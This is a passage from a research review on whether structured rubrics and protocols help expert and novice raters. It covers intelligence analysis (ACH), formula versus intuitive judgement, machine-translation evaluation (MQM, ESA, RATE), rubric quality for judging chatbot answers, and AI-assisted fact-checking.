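| A guard says the power was off and the doors were locked | −2 | −1 |
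| **Sum of negative ratings (used by ACH)** | **−2** | **−1** |
| Sum of all ratings | 6 | 0 |

ACH ranks arson first, even though four of the five items strongly suggest an electrical fault. It ignores supporting evidence because Heuer thought analysts should try to disprove explanations, as scientists do. Mandel and colleagues object that, although one black swan disproves "all swans are white", a single guard's report rarely disproves an account of one particular event. ACH also has no step for base rates, such as how often warehouse fires turn out to be arson.

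The ratings themselves are rather loosely defined. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against explanation A, giving it a total of −5, and that three items count more heavily against B. If they disagree about how strong an inconsistency must be to score −2, they could give B totals of −6, −5 and −3. The first analyst would then rank A above B, the second would rank them equally, and the third would rank B above A. (Mandel and colleagues use this example but mistakenly swap the first and third rankings.) A rubric with vague score levels can cause the same problem.

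ACH does leave a record. A guide titled *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it for controversial issues, where analysts may need to show what they considered and how they reached their judgement. Having that record could justify using ACH even if it didn't improve accuracy, provided it didn't reduce it.

### Professionals with and without analysis experience

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) reports the experiment closest to a test of expertise reversal, in which ACH significantly reduced bias only in people without experience of intelligence analysis. An earlier technical report by Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) describes the experiment in more detail.

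The participants were 24 employees of a research and development company. Twelve had worked in intelligence analysis, for one to 18 years (median 9.5). The researchers randomly assigned 12 of the 24 to use ACH, then asked everyone to assess three explanations for the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa: that a crew member rammed the gunpowder in too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that the gun captain planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15. After each round, they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely each seemed.

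The researchers measured bias by correlating the points people gave an explanation after one round with their ratings of the next round's evidence for it. A strong positive correlation means people gave new evidence more weight when it supported what they already believed.

| Correlation between earlier belief and rating of new evidence | Without ACH | With ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intelligence experience | 0.774 (5 people) | 0.193 (7 people) |
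| Intelligence experience | 0.176 (7 people) | 0.303 (5 people) |

ACH reduced inexperienced people's bias to about the level that experienced people showed without it. Experienced people showed more bias with ACH, but the difference was not statistically significant. These averages are consistent with ACH helping inexperienced people and hindering experienced people, but also with it having no effect on experienced people, who had little bias to remove.

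Cheikes and colleagues compared ACH users with non-users separately in each group but did not test whether the effect of ACH differed between the groups. A rough calculation from their correlations puts that difference at 3.4 standard errors. This would be strong evidence if all 216 observations were independent, but they came from 24 people who supplied nine each. Allowing for the small number of people behind each correlation reduces the figure to about 2.4, and allowing for the overlap between the nine observations would reduce it further.

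The researchers also hadn't planned to compare these groups, and they describe the presence of 12 analysts among the volunteers as "fortuitous". Across all 24 participants, the correlation did not differ significantly without ACH (0.359) and with it (0.282). Subgroup results found after a non-significant overall result often don't replicate.

Timing is another possible explanation. People using ACH rated each item as they read it, whereas the others rated all 60 at the end, after they had settled on an opinion. Rating late could have made the inexperienced people without ACH look more biased than they were while reading. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign of this among the experienced participants, but they did not run the same check on the inexperienced ones, even though the result for that group depends on it.

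Even if the interaction is real, it concerns bias, not accuracy. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't show whether ACH led anyone to the right answer. ACH also didn't make people significantly more willing to give up the explanation they had favoured after the first round.

### Tests on practising analysts

Mandel and colleagues gave 50 UK intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. They randomly assigned half to learn and use ACH and let the other half work however they liked. The analysts had to decide which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the tribes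 probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, in the same order.

Analysts' probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = .14). Both groups' probabilities added up to far more than 100%, on average 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

However, analysts with ACH were much better at judging which characteristics were informative. Their ratings of usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of how much each characteristic helps, against 0.17 for analysts without ACH. Analysts without ACH who judged usefulness better also gave more accurate probabilities about the tribe, but this was not true of analysts with ACH. So the technique seems to have helped analysts assess each characteristic but not combine them.

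*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the analysts' notes from the same experiment, which suggest why. Only five of the 25 analysts using ACH added up the inconsistent evidence alone, as they had been trained to do. Nineteen counted both supporting and conflicting evidence, which is more sensible but isn't ACH. Fourteen never reordered their table by how informative the evidence was, although they were instructed to.

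ACH also made analysts less consistent in some respects. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently, compared with four of the nine analysts without ACH whose scoring the researchers could check. Nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table, but there was no such mismatch among the 16 analysts without ACH whose work allowed the comparison. Three ACH users considered the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 analysts without ACH. Even so, the two groups picked the right tribe about equally often (36% with ACH and 33% without).

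Most of the comparison group structured the task themselves. Twenty of the 25 members reorganised the information, and 14 of them drew a table like the one in ACH. Experts told to work "freely" may also use a private checklist, as the cardiology fellows in the ECG experiments said they often did. So a study that finds no benefit from a formal protocol may be comparing it with the expert's own protocol.

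### Is the problem experience or ACH?

Structure may interfere with the way experienced people reason, or ACH may simply be a poor method for anyone. ACH should still help beginners if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is.

Most of the later evidence points to ACH. The UK analysts had spent an average of only 14 months in the job, so by the standards of the battleship experiment most were closer to novices than to experts, yet ACH did not make them more accurate. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel. The graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, using background checks and informants of varying reliability. ACH did not improve their logical consistency on any measure. When they saw pairs of cases with the same structure but the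 two explanations swapped, their probabilities differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it (*p* = .051).

The graduates who used ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. A report from an informant who was as likely to be wrong as right should have counted equally for both explanations, but it moved their ratings about 32% as far as a completely reliable report would have. Karvetski and Mandel didn't collect these ratings from the other group, so the study shows that ACH didn't prevent the error but not whether ACH caused it.

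In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) describe a trial with 191 law students in which ACH again made no difference to how participants searched for evidence or rated a suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used the table. The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by John Wilcox and David Mandel, covers six experiments and concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm. Mandel co-wrote several of the reviewed studies, but other researchers have also found no benefit. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence.

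A poor method could still harm experts more than novices, by replacing a better one they already use. Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems whose answers showed how they weighed evidence. About 66% balanced the evidence for and against each explanation, 19% used only supporting evidence, and 15% used only conflicting evidence, which is the ACH rule. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who balanced both kinds changed their answer appropriately, compared with 33% of those who used only conflicting evidence. Switching to the ACH rule would probably have made most of these analysts' judgements worse.

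By contrast, 56.5% of 161 staff and students at a UK university relied only on supporting evidence in one of the same problems. They had more bias to correct, as did the inexperienced participants in the battleship experiment. But military analysts and university students differ in many ways besides their experience with evidence. For example, the analysts scored far higher on a short test of resisting intuitive wrong answers.

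Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH may harm the best analysts most and help the worst somewhat, because it shifts attention from the problem to the steps of the technique. They didn't test this. Distraction is a different explanation from redundancy, because the steps can distract analysts even when they contain nothing the analysts already know.

Small changes to layout can matter too. In the university study, people who saw the explanations as rows and the evidence as columns were more likely to take conflicting evidence into account than to ignore it. Neither the standard ACH layout nor plain text had this benefit. Dhami and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to read all the evidence about one explanation before moving to the next. If so, part of the trouble with ACH may come from the orientation of its table. Developers could test different layouts of a rubric before concluding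 that raters don't need one.

*Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with another step-by-step method, based on Bayes's theorem, which has a much sounder rule for combining evidence. Neither method improved accuracy, so ACH's bad rule for combining evidence can't fully explain its poor results.

### Separate scores combined by formula

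Much older research gives the best reason to make experts break up their judgements. Psychologists have compared intuitive combination, in which an expert forms an overall opinion from the evidence, with mechanical combination, in which a fixed formula turns the same kind of evidence into a prediction. The formula usually predicts at least as well as the expert.

A meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour (Grove and colleagues, 2000) found that mechanical predictions were on average about 10% more accurate than intuitive ones. Mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and intuitive predictions in only 6% to 16%. The advantage didn't depend on how experienced the judges were, which counts against letting experts combine evidence as they like.

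A meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues (2013) of hiring and university admissions found a larger gap. Predictions correlated at 0.44 with later job performance when a formula combined the information, and at 0.28 when people combined it by judgement. Many of those people knew the jobs and organisations well.

In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, scored individual features of the tissue, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long patients survived, but a formula that combined their scores for individual features predicted survival to some extent. The pathologists could see relevant features in the tissue but couldn't weigh them properly. The formula also had an advantage, because Einhorn derived its weights from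 survival data.

These pathologists scored the parts first and still gave poor overall ratings, so splitting the judgement wasn't enough. Similarly, analysts using ACH became better at judging which evidence was useful without becoming more accurate. Both results suggest that raters who fill in an analytic rubric and then choose an overall score intuitively may lose much of the rubric's benefit.

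Formulas help partly because they are consistent. Suppose an expert's weights are right on average but vary randomly from case to case, and this variation accounts for a quarter of the variance in their judgements. If a formula using their average weights correlates 0.50 with the truth, the expert's own judgements will correlate 0.50 × √0.75, or 0.43. Lewis Goldberg found this pattern in 1970 among clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests, where a formula imitating each clinician's judgements was generally slightly more accurate than the clinician.

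Analysts used ACH inconsistently, changing their scoring from row to row and sometimes ignoring their own totals. Even if they had followed the instructions exactly, the formula would have discarded supporting evidence. The research on mechanical combination supports reasonable formulas applied consistently, so the failure of ACH doesn't count against that research.

Mandel and colleagues also tried correcting the analysts' probabilities by formula afterwards. For example, if an analyst gives four explanations 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, the simplest correction subtracts five points from each to bring the total to 100%. Corrections of this kind cut the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, a reduction of 35%. Averaging the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts cut it to nine points, a total reduction of 61%.

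These gains are less impressive than they look. Random numbers also improved, from an average error of 33 points to 21, because the correction made them add up to 100%. Averaging reduced the error in random numbers about as much as in the analysts' answers, although it improved the ranking of the four tribes only for the analysts' answers. All the figures come from one problem with one correct set of probabilities. Still, the correction required no change in how anyone worked, and it removed almost all of the difference between analysts with and without ACH. A developer can similarly adjust for a strict rater or average several raters' scores without giving an expert a longer form.

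### The broken leg problem

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book started the debate about formulas, also supplied the standard objection to them. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Facts like this are too rare and varied for a formula to include them all, and experts are most likely to recognise them.

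Experts tend to see too many exceptions that seem to justify overruling a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed research in which clinicians could overrule a formula and found that they usually did worse than if they had followed it every time. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person, even though an interview is a good chance to discover unusual facts.

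Overruling a formula is hard to do well when most of its verdicts are already right. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time. If an expert reverses ten of its verdicts at random, about two reversals will correct a mistake and eight will introduce one. To improve on the formula, the expert must pick out cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, even though it is wrong in only 20% of cases overall.

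That may be easier in AI rating than in predicting human behaviour. Predicting whether a patient will relapse depends on many weak clues, but a lethal dose in a medical answer is decisive once somebody notices it. A pharmacist would be right to overrule a rubric that barely penalised the overdose in Farrow and colleagues' example. A developer could let experts fail an answer outright if they name the error, then check a sample of those decisions to see whether they are right more often than the formula. Experts would then score the ordinary parts and leave the arithmetic to a computer, but could still act on errors the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

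### When does splitting an estimate help?

Research on estimating quantities shows more clearly when decomposition goes wrong. To estimate how many litres of milk a city drinks in a year, someone can guess the total or multiply estimates of the population, the share of people who drink milk and how much each drinker has in a year. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly assigned 151 people to answer questions either directly or in parts. Answering in parts was more accurate, especially when people knew little about the quantity.

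MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that decomposition can also make estimates worse. They first reanalysed two earlier studies, in which decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but not on six others. They then ran experiments with ten problems and 280 people, who made 1,078 estimates. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, but often reduced accuracy on the others.

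When people multiply their estimates of the parts, the errors accumulate. If someone's estimates of three parts are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (two to the power of √3). That is much better than a direct guess for someone whose guess would be wrong by a factor of ten, but worse for someone who already knows the total to within a factor of 1.5.

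This resembles an expertise reversal, but the experiments compared quantities that people knew well with quantities they knew badly, rather than experts with novices. An expert usually knows both the parts and the whole better than a novice does. If the expert's estimates of the parts are wrong by a factor of only 1.2, the product will be wrong by a factor of about 1.37, and decomposition will still help unless the expert's direct estimate is more accurate than that. So decomposition may help experts with questions that are new to them but make them less accurate on questions they answer every day.

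Errors accumulate in a similar way when a rater checks an AI answer claim by claim and rejects it if any claim seems false. Suppose each answer makes four claims, and half of the answers are entirely correct while the other half contain one false claim. An expert who judges each claim correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, will reject 96% of the faulty answers but accept only 81% of the correct ones, because all four verdicts must be right. Their overall accuracy is about 89%, slightly lower than that of an expert who judges whole answers and gets 90% right.

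A novice who judges each claim correctly 85% of the time would judge about 72% of answers correctly, a large gain if they would otherwise get 60% right. But they would reject almost half of the correct answers. Requiring a second opinion before rejecting an answer over a single claim would reduce these mistaken rejections for both raters, but would let a few more false claims through.

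## How do raters of different skill judge AI output under structured protocols?

Researchers have compared rating protocols most carefully for machine translation. Much of this work uses the annual contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people judge the output of competing systems. The organisers first asked raters for separate accuracy and fluency scores, then for rankings, and from 2017 for a single score out of 100. As the systems improved, their remaining errors became harder to spot, and researchers began asking raters to mark each error.

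### Three ways to score a translation

In an example from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), a gardener writes, "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted." The German translation says that all the cabbages, kale and lard are transplanted.

In the simplest protocol, raters give an overall score from 0 to 100. One rater might give this translation 40 because most of the sentence is right, and another might give it 10 because it mistakenly refers to transplanting lard. The developer can't tell from either score what went wrong.

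Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) breaks the judgement into parts by having the rater highlight each error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then adds up the penalties. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets the penalty at 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. If the rater calls "lard" a major error and "cabbages" a minor one, the total is 6. Freitag and colleagues tried several weights for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

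Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops MQM's error categories. The rater marks each of the two words as a major or minor error, then scores the whole translation from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. The rater in the study gave this translation 17. ESA combines decomposition with a holistic rating, while MQM calculates the final score with the formula.

### Crowd workers and professionals on the same scale

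The best-known evidence that skill matters comes from Freitag and colleagues, who collected new ratings of translations from the 2020 contest. Crowd workers and professional translators used the same simple 0-to-6 scale, and a separate group of professionals used MQM. The table shows some of the average scores for English-to-German translations.

| Translation | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM penalty (lower is better) |
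| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human translation, heavily paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

Crowd workers rated the best human translation 0.20 points above the best machine translation, while professionals using the same scale rated it 1.21 points above. Crowd workers also preferred the best machine translation to the paraphrased human one. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original. For Chinese to English, crowd workers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. Professionals ranked both human translations above every machine translation with either rating method.

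Professionals ranked the systems in much the same order with both methods, so MQM made less difference than the choice of raters. The results can't show whether MQM made professionals more accurate, because Freitag and colleagues treated the MQM scores as the standard. No crowd workers used MQM, so the study has only three of the four combinations of rater and method needed to test for a reversal.

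*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) also found that the two kinds of score led to similar conclusions. Professionals assessed more than a million words of literary translation with MQM and gave each translation an overall score. One method of revising AI translations did best on both measures, and another did worst on both. But the same people gave both scores, so marking errors may have influenced their overall impressions.

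Professionals also agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), professional translators who ranked translations had a kappa of 0.254, compared with 0.130 for non-experts, so agreement was low in both groups.

### Students judging literary translation

*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) tested the group missing from the 2021 study by asking students to judge literary translations with MQM, on a scale from 0 to 6, and by choosing the best and worst of four or five versions. Professional translators used the same scale and also marked errors freely, without MQM's categories. The researchers assumed that published human translations were better than machine ones and measured how often raters preferred them to translations from the leading AI systems.

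For the three language pairs that both groups judged, students preferred the human translation 48% of the time with the scale and 47% with MQM. Professionals preferred it 94% of the time with the scale. So MQM did not narrow the gap, although structure should help novices most. Students did much better when they just chose the best and worst versions, preferring the human translation 78% of the time.

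Part of that improvement may come from ruling out ties. Two translations with no marked errors get the same MQM score, and the students marked no errors in about a sixth of GPT-4o's translations. Zhang and colleagues counted a tie as a failure to recognise the human translation. Comparing fewer versions at once may also have helped the students.

Still, the students used MQM with care and some skill, preferring the human version to the weaker systems' translations 91% of the time. They could find outright mistakes, but the best AI translations had few and fell short mainly in wording and style. Combining the students' MQM and scale scores raised their success rate by up to 20 percentage points for German to English and by about 5 for the other language pairs.

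The professionals objected to counting errors in good literary translation. A translator may deliberately leave something out or change the meaning slightly to make the text read better, and an MQM rater could mark this as a mistake. A professional who followed the scheme strictly might then fail to record the quality that they can see and a student can't. The study didn't test this, because no professional used MQM. It also had only one or two professionals for each language pair and relied mainly on one student for each.

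### Marking errors before giving a score

ESA's designers wanted a protocol that didn't need MQM specialists. To test it, Kocmi and colleagues took English-to-German translations from the 2023 contest, 12 by machines and one by a person. Eight bilingual speakers and a separate group of ten translators rated them with ESA. Ten professionals with MQM experience rated them with MQM.

The researchers then compared the rankings with MQM ratings from the original contest. ESA and the new MQM ratings each put 74 of 78 pairs of systems (94.9%) in the same order as the original ratings. Overall scores collected at the contest from raters who didn't mark errors agreed with the original ratings noticeably less often.

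ESA was also faster. The typical ESA rater took 34 seconds per passage and the typical MQM rater took 49, which Kocmi and colleagues report as a 32% reduction. Pooling all the raters' times gives a smaller reduction of 23%. MQM specialists earned twice as much per hour as ESA raters, so at the typical speeds an ESA rating cost about a third as much in wages.

Less specialised raters using a simpler protocol therefore matched specialists using a more detailed one. But the bilingual speakers used only ESA and the MQM specialists used only MQM, so the study can't show whether either protocol suits one group better. Some of the time saved may also have been due to differences between the raters rather than the protocols.

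The raters' overall scores were better than a formula applied to their own marks. This seems to conflict with research on clinicians and job candidates, in which formulas usually beat intuition. One reason is that the translation formula is crude. Another sentence in the study, "I've entered the burrata dimension", became a German sentence about entering data. The German verb has two separate parts, so the rater marked one mistake twice. If the rater called the mistake major, the formula would deduct 10 points, more than the 6 for transplanting lard. Yet the rater gave the burrata translation an overall score of 70 and the lard translation 17.

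Raters may also notice problems that they don't mark. Kocmi and colleagues planted errors by replacing parts of some translations with random words. ESA raters marked only 56% of the planted errors but gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. Chance explains some of the difference, since a rater who misses the damage may still score that version lower. If this happened for half of the missed errors, the damaged version would score lower 78% of the time. MQM specialists marked 76% of the planted errors, but their scores were lower for the damaged version only 78% of the time.

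The overall score seems to have been most useful for the bilingual speakers. Kendall's tau measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items, with 1 meaning identical order. For individual passages, the bilingual speakers' overall scores had a tau of 0.227 with the original MQM scores, compared with 0.170 for the formula. For translators, the figures were 0.250 and 0.236. Bilingual speakers may sense that a translation is poor without being able to say why. But these differences are small, and the paper describes the bilingual speakers as experienced annotators, so they were not really beginners.

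### How much depends on the raters?

In the same study, both groups who used MQM were professionals, but the original contest raters marked 3.37 errors per passage and the new specialists marked 0.53 in the same translations. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the choice of raters, although the software and the order of the texts also differed. With ESA, translators marked about twice as many errors as bilingual speakers.

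*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found a similar difference. It introduced RATE, a more detailed protocol in which raters grade errors on five levels of severity and score accuracy and fluency separately. Professional translators using RATE found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked with ESA, while WMT's annotators found only 21% of the errors the professionals had marked. But another set of ESA ratings included 52% of the RATE errors. Both sets of ratings used ESA, so the protocol can't explain the difference between 21% and 52%.

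In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) gave RATE to experts, who were professional linguists, and to less trained raters, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no formal translation training. The raters judged 600 translations from English to Russian, and the researchers compared their marks with those of two other experts.

| Raters and protocol | Experts' errors also found | Own marks that matched an expert's | Pairs ranked as experts ranked them |
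| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, RATE, two translations together | 46.8% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Untrained in translation, RATE, two together | 39.3% | 47.1% | 68.0% |
| Untrained in translation, RATE, one at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| WMT annotators, ESA | 12.3% | 61.9% | 42.7% |

With RATE, people untrained in translation came fairly close to experts. They found fewer of the reference errors, but the errors they did mark were at least as likely to match an expert's. They missed fewer errors when shown two translations of the same text together. This might have helped experts just as much, but no expert worked on one translation at a time, so the effect on them is unknown.

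Nobody rated these translations without a structured protocol, so the study doesn't show whether RATE helped either group. Its answer key also came from experts using RATE, which favours raters who have learned to apply it as those experts do. The experts found less than half of the errors that their fellow experts marked, so some of the other raters' supposed false alarms may have been real translation errors that the reference expert missed.

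Besides these two groups, developers can now use AI evaluators. The best one that Popov and colleagues built, which combines three models, found 60.3% of the errors that the experts found and ranked 69.3% of pairs as the experts did. It was slightly better at ranking than the people untrained in translation but worse than the experts. It cost about a twentieth as much as the experts.

### Letting experts check the marks again

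Experts miss errors even with a detailed protocol. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators who regularly use the MQM protocol to review error annotations made earlier by themselves, a colleague or an AI system. The translators could change or delete these annotations and add new ones.

When translators reviewed their own error marks, they deleted about a tenth of them and added 30% to 41% more, depending on the language pair. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted 21% to 25% and added 55% to 59%. Review seems to have helped mainly by finding missed errors rather than by removing false marks.

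The heart specialists described earlier gained almost nothing from looking at an ECG again, but improved when they used a checklist. Seeing what they had already marked may have helped the translators by freeing them to look elsewhere. But the comparison is loose, because the ECG researchers counted mistakes against a correct diagnosis and the translators had no such standard.

Riley and colleagues measured agreement between separate groups of translators. For English to German, the groups' first-round ratings matched on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, 57% to 58% of the time. After translators in each group reviewed their own or a colleague's marks, agreement rose to about 65%. Because the groups were separate, they couldn't have agreed just by copying each other's marks. They could still have learned to make the same mistakes, so the rise in agreement is weaker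 evidence than a rise in accuracy would be.

The researchers also planted false error marks to see whether translators would accept them. Translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones. A few translators accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. Riley and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to less experienced raters, who might add fewer marks for real errors or accept more false ones.

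### Who should write the rubric?

Rubrics for chatbot answers usually list requirements specific to the question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the quality of such a list matters. It used 1,147 pairs of AI answers in which the better one was hard to identify, for example because the worse one was longer or better formatted. People then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers.

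Two people with experience of evaluating AI text judged 100 of these pairs. They chose the better answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 20 to 42 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

One of the questions shows how a poor rubric can mislead a capable rater. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the chatbot to ask for the rate. The AI-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks. A rater who recognises that asking is better must either ignore the rubric or choose the worse answer.

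The experiment tested AI judges without a rubric, but not people, so it doesn't show how much the rubrics helped or hurt the two human raters. If the raters would have got 80% right unaided, the AI-written rubrics made them much worse. If they would have got 60%, the AI-written rubrics made little difference and the human-written ones helped a lot.

| Judge | No rubric | AI-written rubric | Human-written rubric |
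| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people, 100 pairs | Not tested | 61% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, all pairs | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all pairs | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

AI judges did no worse with a poor rubric than with none, and DeepSeek did considerably better. People might respond differently, especially those who would do well without a rubric, because a poor one could mislead them on more questions they would otherwise get right.

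The quality of the rubric mattered far more than whether a person or an AI used it. On the same 100 pairs, Gemini was right 83% of the time with human-written rubrics and 54% with its own. Using human-written rubrics instead of Gemini's added 29 points for Gemini and 31 for people, while people beat Gemini by only 7 to 9 points with the same rubric. A developer who hires better raters but gives them a poor rubric may gain little accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested models up to Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models may write better rubrics.

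A short rubric can work well. When Gemini 3 Flash received two randomly chosen criteria from each human-written rubric, its accuracy was 75.4%, and it got about two-thirds of the improvement that the full rubric gave it. AI-written rubrics often had more than 13 criteria but left out about half of what the human writers considered essential. If this holds for people, developers could give experts a few well-chosen criteria and avoid most of the repetition that cognitive load theory predicts would hinder them.

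### Wording, examples and the scoring rule

Developers sometimes simplify a rubric for less experienced raters, which makes it hard to compare those raters with experts. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 108 students' ratings of arguments from online debates with those of three experts. The students used simplified definitions, while the experts had used the full ones. For example, the experts' guide referred to whether a premise was "worthy of being believed", and the students' version to whether the reasons "could be true".

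The students gave high ratings more often than the experts did. Novices may be more lenient, but the easier wording of the students' definitions may also have lowered the standard for any rater, since GPT-3.5 gave more high ratings with those definitions than with the experts'. Only a study that gave both versions to both groups could separate the effect of wording from that of expertise.

There is some evidence that detailed instructions help most when raters know little. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wu and Quinn (2017) on instructions for crowd workers. Naming the tools to use and giving concrete examples improved accuracy specifically when workers lacked knowledge relevant to the task. This is consistent with experts gaining less from detail, but it doesn't show that detail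 harms them.

Examples may matter more than full definitions. Popov and colleagues gave an AI evaluator three versions of the RATE instructions and measured how well its marks matched the experts', using an F1 score from 0 to 100. The evaluator scored 34.2 with brief instructions, 31.2 with full definitions, and 39.3 with full definitions and examples. The speaking examiners described earlier also seemed to rely heavily on scored examples. Translation researchers have started to describe score levels more concretely for human raters. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), which has raters compare several translations at once, explains that a score of 65 to 80 means a translation needs only light proofreading.

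Even when raters agree on every criterion, the rule for combining the criteria can change the verdict. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scored AI answers to 615 business school questions against rubrics based on instructors' solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% with credit for each criterion met, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of questions. An AI judge did the scoring, but the choice of rule would affect human raters' scores in the same way.

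Patel and colleagues consider partial credit the fairer measure for open-ended questions, since many instructors would accept an answer that missed a minor point. But partial credit would be badly misleading for a medical answer that included one lethal dose. An expert can usually tell whether a flaw is minor or serious, but a rubric with equal weights treats both the same. ESA avoids this by letting the rater give an overall score after marking the errors, so one serious mistake can count for as much as the rater thinks it should.

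## Does AI assistance stop helping raters as they improve?

The translation studies compared people who already differed in skill. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran three waves of experiments on one pool of crowd workers, whose accuracy rose over time. Seeing part of an AI assistant's report helped the workers in the second wave. In the third, the partial report made no clear difference, and the full report made them less accurate. This is the closest result to an expertise reversal in research on AI oversight, although neither version of the report went from helping in one wave to hindering in a later one.

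### How the assistant checks a sentence

Raters saw a user's question, Gemini's answer, and one sentence from the answer to judge. In a typical example, someone asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three people from a separate pool trained in fact-checking also labelled each sentence, and their majority label counted as correct.

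The assistant is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained on fact-checks written by people. Given a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, it separates the claim that strawberries contain the vitamin from the claim that they contain a significant share of the recommended daily amount. It searches the web until it has enough information on both, then selects word-for-word quotations, including one that adults need 40 mg a day and another that 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg. It explains what the quotations imply for each claim and rates the claim. It then rates the whole sentence as accurate only if every claim is accurate.

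To measure the assistant's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. They used the majority verdict as the assistant's rating and the share of outputs that agreed with it as its confidence. If 30 of 33 outputs rate a sentence accurate, confidence is 91%. Confidence can't fall below 50% because there are only two possible verdicts.

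### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

In the first wave, people rated all 1,918 sentences without help and did worse than the AI overall, but better where its confidence was low. Jain and colleagues therefore tried accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and using the human majority for the other 280 sentences. This was right on 89.3% of sentences, against 87.7% for the AI alone (*p* = .012). The gain is small because those 280 sentences were only 15% of the total, though people were about 11 points better than the AI on them. The gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold to work well on these.

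This kind of routing makes it harder for an assistant to be useful, because raters would get help on the sentences where the AI was less accurate than they were. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept but on only 60.5% of those it passed to people.

### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

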